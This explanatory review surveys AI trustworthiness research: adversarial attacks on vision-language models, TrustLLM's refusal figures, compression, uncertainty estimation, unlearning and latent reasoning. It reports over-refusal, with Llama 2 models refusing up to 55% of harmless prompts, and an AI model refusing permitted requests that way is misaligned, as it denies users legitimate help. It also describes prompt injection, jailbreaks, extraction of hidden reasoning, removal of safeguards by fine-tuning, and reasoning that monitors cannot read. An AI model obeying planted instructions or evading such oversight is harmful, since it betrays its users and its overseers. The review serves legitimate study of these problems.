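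The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker than the table makes it appear. The results for the security instruction come from only two runs per setting. The instruction also helped Delta2 only when the team began the model's answer with a correct description of the picture. Without that opening, it had little effect on any of the three models. The repetition test used 12 combinations of image and question, which is better, but it helped the models with a sentence containing the right answer, which few real users could supply.

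The later Attack-Bard test is closer to ordinary use. Asking the models to reason before choosing a label raised accuracy on attacked images from 38% to 44.5% for plain LLaVA, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62% to 73% for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but they used a strict threshold, and plain LLaVA's gain would have passed the more common one.

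Size did not make up for missing adversarial training. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, with 90 billion parameters, labelled 63.5% of the clean images correctly but only 27% of the attacked ones, and reasoning added half a point. Delta2 scored 62% on both sets without reasoning. Delta2's test was easier, with 30 possible labels instead of 1,000, but comparing how much each model's accuracy fell under attack is still informative.

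The team also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. In tests with 200 images and 30 evaluations, thousands of extra tokens (word fragments) of reasoning made the original model only slightly more robust. The gain became significant after the team gave the model's image-processing part light adversarial training. On an attacked photograph of a weevil, the insect's characteristic snout came up 28 times in the retrained model's reasoning and four times in the original's. The original model concluded that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer.

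The appendix reports that adversarial training left some versions of InternVL more robust than others but less accurate on clean images. These versions gained less from longer reasoning, which complicates the idea that the most robust models always gain most. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the available improvement. The hypothesis may therefore describe the step from no robustness to some better than it describes later steps. In the 2026 ICLR version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, they recommend combining training-time and inference-time defences.

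### When attackers can read the reasoning

Long reasoning also gives an attacker more to exploit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When only the final answer counted, their results agreed with OpenAI's. With the smallest budget, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of malicious instructions planted in its input, and with the largest it ignored about 75%.

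The trend reversed when they examined the reasoning itself. For a model called R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases where the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. Probability explains the drop. If each token has at least a chance *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of *L* tokens does so is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. When *p* is one in 10,000, this minimum is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

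How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction usually cares about the final output, so the fall from 90% to 20% is less alarming than it looks, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Leaked secrets are more serious, because a password is compromised as soon as it appears anywhere the attacker can see. On a test for such leaks, the same model's robustness fell by roughly 60%.

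McDonald and colleagues reply that their method needs relatively little extra compute, and that they can add it by lengthening the prompt instead of the model's reasoning. That is true of the repeated sentences, but not of InternVL, which gained from thousands of tokens of reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helps only partly, since attackers in a public contest extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can call other software while it reasons may also do damage before it answers. When Wu and colleagues simulated such calls, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

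## How trustworthy are large language models, and what makes them more or less so?

Besides resisting attacks, an LLM should get its facts right, protect private information, treat people fairly and answer reasonable requests. TrustLLM, the evaluation that Kailkhura discussed with LLNL in 2024, was an attempt to measure all of these together. Kailkhura was its only LLNL author. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so the scores are out of date, but some of the patterns have lasted.

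### What TrustLLM measured

In *TrustLLM* (2024), Sun, Huang and colleagues reviewed about 500 papers and divided trustworthiness into eight dimensions. They tested six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, which covers whether a model can tell right from wrong. They left transparency (how much people can find out about a system and its outputs) and accountability (an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct) out of the benchmark because both are hard to measure.

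The team tested 16 models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, on more than 30 datasets. GPT-4 was the best at recognizing stereotypes, but it correctly labeled sentences as a stereotype, the opposite of one, or neither only 65% of the time. The rate at which models agreed with stereotyped statements ranged from 0.5% to almost 60%. Nearly all the models revealed some private information in a test based on emails from the company Enron. More capable models were generally more trustworthy. Commercial models usually did better than those anyone can download, although Llama 2 outperformed the commercial ones on many tasks.

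The problem with Llama 2 was instead that it refused harmless requests. The team tested models with 200 prompts that sound alarming but are innocent, such as "How can I kill a Windows process?", and 1,300 "jailbreak" prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The table shows how often eight of the models refused each kind.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
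|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70b | 97.4% | 31.5% |
| Llama2-13b | 95.9% | 55.0% |
| Llama2-7b | 94.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.0% | 46.0% |
| Vicuna-33b | 58.5% | 3.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 48.6% | 37.7% |
| Baichuan-13b | 25.0% | 19.0% |

Huang, Sun and colleagues reported in *Position*, the 2024 conference version of the paper, that Llama2-7b refused 57% of harmless prompts, but the detailed results in the longer version give 49%.

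Sun and colleagues concluded that the more a model refuses harmless prompts, the better it resists jailbreaks and misuse. Their figures support this only weakly for jailbreaks, with a correlation of about 0.2 across the 16 models. GPT-4 did well at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts, while Mistral-7b and PaLM 2 did badly at both. Developers therefore don't have to accept needless refusals to make a model safe. The team says many models refuse harmless prompts because they memorized alarming words like "kill" instead of learning to recognize what a user wants.

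### Why a single total would mislead

A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak and never leak a secret, but nobody could use it. Real models also do well on some measures and badly on others. GPT-4 ranked first at recognizing stereotypes, but of all 16 models it produced the most toxic text on average once a jailbreak had worked. Baidu's ERNIE produced the least toxic text but refused 38.5% of the harmless prompts. Combining such scores requires deciding how much toxicity matters compared with needless refusals, and the answer is different for a public chatbot and a laboratory assistant.

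A successor study, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), does publish overall scores. The University of Notre Dame led the study, and Kailkhura is not an author. Its benchmark, TrustGen, generates new test cases as it runs, because fixed tests go out of date and can end up in a model's training data. The 19 language models averaged between 74.9 and 82.8 out of 100, and the team concluded that the gaps between leading models had narrowed. Some open models had caught up with proprietary ones, with Llama-3.1-70B scoring 82.4 and GPT-4o 82.6. Truthfulness remained weak, with a best score of 68, and some models were still too cautious about harmless requests.

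Models with similar average scores can differ widely in individual categories. OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o average 82.8 and 82.6, but o1-mini scored 69.5 on ethics and GPT-4o scored 78.5. The averages may also be wrong, because they include fairness and privacy scores that are identical to two decimal places for 16 of the 19 models, which looks like a copying error.

Neither benchmark can show how badly a model might behave in the worst case. In the conference version of TrustLLM, the team wrote that rigorous certification is often desirable for "mission-critical systems" and gave three reasons for not attempting it. LLMs were far larger than any network in the verification competitions, certified training would take too much computation at that scale, and researchers could write exact specifications only for simple changes to text, such as swapping synonyms. Kaidi Xu and Huan Zhang, who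 helped lead the work on auto_LiRPA, also worked on TrustLLM. Those reasons explain better than Kailkhura's interviews do why people who favour proofs would spend time on benchmarks.

### What compression does to trustworthiness

LLMs are expensive to run, so developers often compress them. Kailkhura's colleagues had found that some compressed image classifiers handle fog and noise as well as full-size ones. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, looked for similar effects in language models. The lead authors were at the University of Texas at Austin, Drexel University and MIT, and four of the other authors were at LLNL.

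The researchers compressed three models with 13 billion parameters each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna. Two of the five compression methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits than the usual 16. The other three, SparseGPT, Wanda and magnitude pruning, delete weights. In this study they deleted two of every four, a pattern that can let graphics chips run the model faster. Either storing weights in 8 bits or deleting half of them cuts the model to about the size of one with 7 billion parameters, which makes the comparison fair.

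The team then scored the models from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions of trust and on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The table shows how each method changed the scores of Llama 2 Chat, in points.

| Test | AWQ, 8-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | SparseGPT | Wanda | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.0 | 0.0 | −13.3 | −17.9 | −19.2 |
| Adversarial text | 0.0 | −0.3 | +3.1 | +2.4 | +9.0 |
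| Unfamiliar kinds of text | 0.0 | +0.7 | −7.9 | −14.3 | −7.5 |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | −0.1 | +0.8 | −16.8 | −16.4 | −14.3 |
| Ethics | −0.8 | −0.4 | −14.8 | −31.8 | −40.2 |
| Fairness | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.4 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Toxicity (higher is better) | +0.2 | +0.1 | −10.2 | −31.7 | −31.6 |
| Privacy | +0.6 | −0.1 | −7.2 | −14.7 | −6.3 |
| Stereotypes | 0.0 | 0.0 | −10.6 | −5.0 | −22.3 |

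With 8-bit quantization, no score fell by more than two points in any of the three models. Pruning was harmful, and its effects were erratic. Wanda, a pruning method, raised Vicuna's ethics score by 22 points but lowered its stereotype score by 38.

Compressing Llama 2 Chat to 4 bits improved it in some respects. Its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 62.8 with AWQ and to 76.3 with GPTQ. The ethics test asks a model to recognize immoral actions, sometimes with an added sentence meant to mislead it, and the 4-bit model was misled by fewer of these sentences. It also refused to answer less often, which accounts for part of the gain. Hong and colleagues caution that such gains were not general and tended to occur where the original model did poorly. The 4-bit GPTQ results for ethics and fairness also varied by more than five points depending on which sample of text the method used to set the weights,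 so a developer could not count on getting the same improvement.

Compression to 3 bits caused the serious damage. The model compressed with GPTQ lost about 8 points on general knowledge, but about 30 on unfamiliar text and 50 on toxicity. It had largely stopped following instructions, including one to avoid toxic content, and it responded to 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test, while less compressed versions responded to between 10% and 60%. The AWQ version did better, losing 3 points on general knowledge and, in its worst result, about 10 on fairness. Someone who checked only general knowledge would have missed most of this damage, so a compressed model needs its own trust tests before anyone deploys it.

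Developers can also save computing power by training a model to reason in fewer words. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that this usually harms at least one of the three dimensions of trustworthiness it measured, though which one varies by model and method. Models trained with the best method stayed close to the original on all three, so shorter reasoning is not harmful in itself.

### When should a user doubt an answer?

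Benchmarks measure a model's average behaviour, but a user wants to know whether to believe a particular answer. An LLM assigns a probability to each token it writes, and low probabilities can be a warning that the answer is unreliable. The simplest measure, predictive entropy, adds up −log *p* over all the tokens. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this gives every token equal weight, although much of the uncertainty comes from words that hardly affect the meaning. Drexel University led the study, and Kailkhura was the only LLNL author.

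Their method, SAR, removes each token in turn and uses a separate model to measure how similar the text remains, on a scale from 0 to 1. The relevance of token *i* is

*Rᵢ* = 1 − similarity(full text, text without token *i*)

The method then divides each *Rᵢ* by the total for the sentence, so that the weights add up to 1, and calculates

uncertainty = Σ (*Rᵢ* / Σ*R*) × (−log *pᵢ*)

One of the paper's examples is the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?", which a model answers with "density of an object". In an illustration with invented numbers, the model gives "density" a probability of 0.8, "of" 0.1, and "an" and "object" 0.9 each. Predictive entropy is 0.22 + 2.30 + 0.11 + 0.11 = 2.74, and most of it comes from "of". With relevance weights of 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, the weighted uncertainty is only 0.30. Swapping the first two probabilities makes the model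 unsure about "density" instead. Predictive entropy is still 2.74, but the weighted figure rises to 1.65 because the doubt is now about the answer rather than the phrasing.

SAR also generates several answers to the same question and lowers the uncertainty scores of those that agree in meaning with the others. Duan and colleagues judged it by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four chat models and two sets of questions, SAR averaged 0.724, compared with 0.653 for semantic entropy, the previous leading method.

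Little of that gain came from weighting the words. Weighting alone scored 0.678, barely more than plain predictive entropy at 0.675, while comparing whole answers alone scored 0.727, slightly better than the two combined. Combining them did help in some other tests with older models. On one set of medical exam questions, SAR scored only about 0.60 to 0.64, too low for a doctor to rely on. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide, and it cannot detect a mistake that a model makes confidently every time.

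### Following doubt through an agent's decisions

An agent makes a series of decisions, and an early guess can affect everything after it. Suppose an agent has to find where a film's director was born, and two directors share the name. It picks one at random, looks up that person's birthplace and reports it with complete confidence. A method that measures uncertainty only at the last step finds none, even though the answer has only a 50% chance of being right.

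Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, addressed this problem in another project that Drexel led with LLNL. They split the uncertainty of decision *yₜ* into two parts:

*H*(*yₜ*) = *H*(*yₜ* | *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁) + Σ *I*(*yₜ*; *yᵢ* | *yᵢ*₊₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the uncertainty that comes from those decisions. It is measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing one decision reduces the uncertainty about another. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is one bit.

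Calculating the inherited uncertainty directly would mean exploring every path, and five options at each of ten steps give almost 10 million paths. UProp instead samples five options, follows one, samples five more, and so on, which takes 50 samples per run. The more the other options at a step differ in meaning from the one it followed, the more uncertainty it estimates that step passes on.

The team tested UProp on operating-system tasks and on questions that require several searches, with models including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. UProp beat methods designed for single answers by 2.3 to 11 percentage points of AUROC. Its estimate assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. Duan and colleagues consider this assumption natural, but it may fail for computer commands, where one wrong character can delete the wrong folder. UProp also averages over complete runs of a task,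 but an agent working on real equipment may get only one run.

### Changing a model's behaviour with little data

Kailkhura has also worked on retraining models to make them safer. For *STAR-1* (2025), researchers from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and LLNL built a safety dataset of only 1,000 examples for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They gathered requests from existing public safety datasets and generated responses that reason through the relevant safety policy before answering. GPT-4o then scored the examples, and the team kept the best. Training on this set improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and reduced reasoning ability by an average of 1.1% across five.

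Such a small dataset probably works because the models can already identify what is harmful and only need training in applying that ability. Safeguards that take so little training to add may also be easy to remove. The TrustLLM team noted that a handful of training examples can remove a model's safeguards.

Unlearning has the opposite aim, which is to make a model lose specific knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon, without retraining it from scratch. Developers give the model a "forget set" of documents and adjust its weights until it can no longer answer questions about them. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Michigan State University and LLNL, examined two leading tests, MUSE and WMDP, the second of which covers knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. As little as 5% of the forget set worked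 about as well as all of it, even when the researchers chose that portion at random. The effect appeared with both NPO and RMU, the popular unlearning methods they highlight.

They attribute most of the effect to a small number of keywords, and training on those keywords alone achieved much of it. Unlearning therefore needs less data than expected, which could be good news for developers. But it also means that a good score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model has lost everything in the forget set. The model may only have learned to fail when certain terms appear, and a test that uses the same terms would not detect this. A stronger benchmark would test the same knowledge in unfamiliar words.

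### Reasoning that people cannot read

Most reasoning models think by writing text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one that reasons in its internal states instead. Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland took part, along with Kailkhura and Bartoldson. The model's first layers turn the text into a set of numbers *e*. A central block of layers *R* then updates an internal state *s* again and again, starting from random values:

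*sᵢ* = *R*(*e*, *sᵢ*₋₁)

After a chosen number of rounds, the last layers turn the state into the next token. A user can run more rounds to give the model more computation without making it larger or having it write extra text. The model has 3.5 billion parameters, and its scores on reasoning tests rose, sometimes dramatically, as its computation increased, up to the amount used by a model with 50 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues call it a proof of concept because they trained only one model at full scale.

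The main objection to models reasoning in internal numbers instead of text is that they are harder to oversee. When a model reasons in text, a person or a monitoring program can look for a mistaken assumption or a plan to break the rules. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, but a list of internal numbers is much harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues present the absence of text as an advantage, because the model can learn without written examples of reasoning and doesn't have to put every thought into words. They also found that the model's internal state settles faster in some contexts than in others, and tends to reach the same result from different random starts. These measurements could show where the model has difficulty, but not what it is working out. Internal reasoning does have one security benefit, since an attacker cannot copy a password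 from a chain of thought the model never writes.
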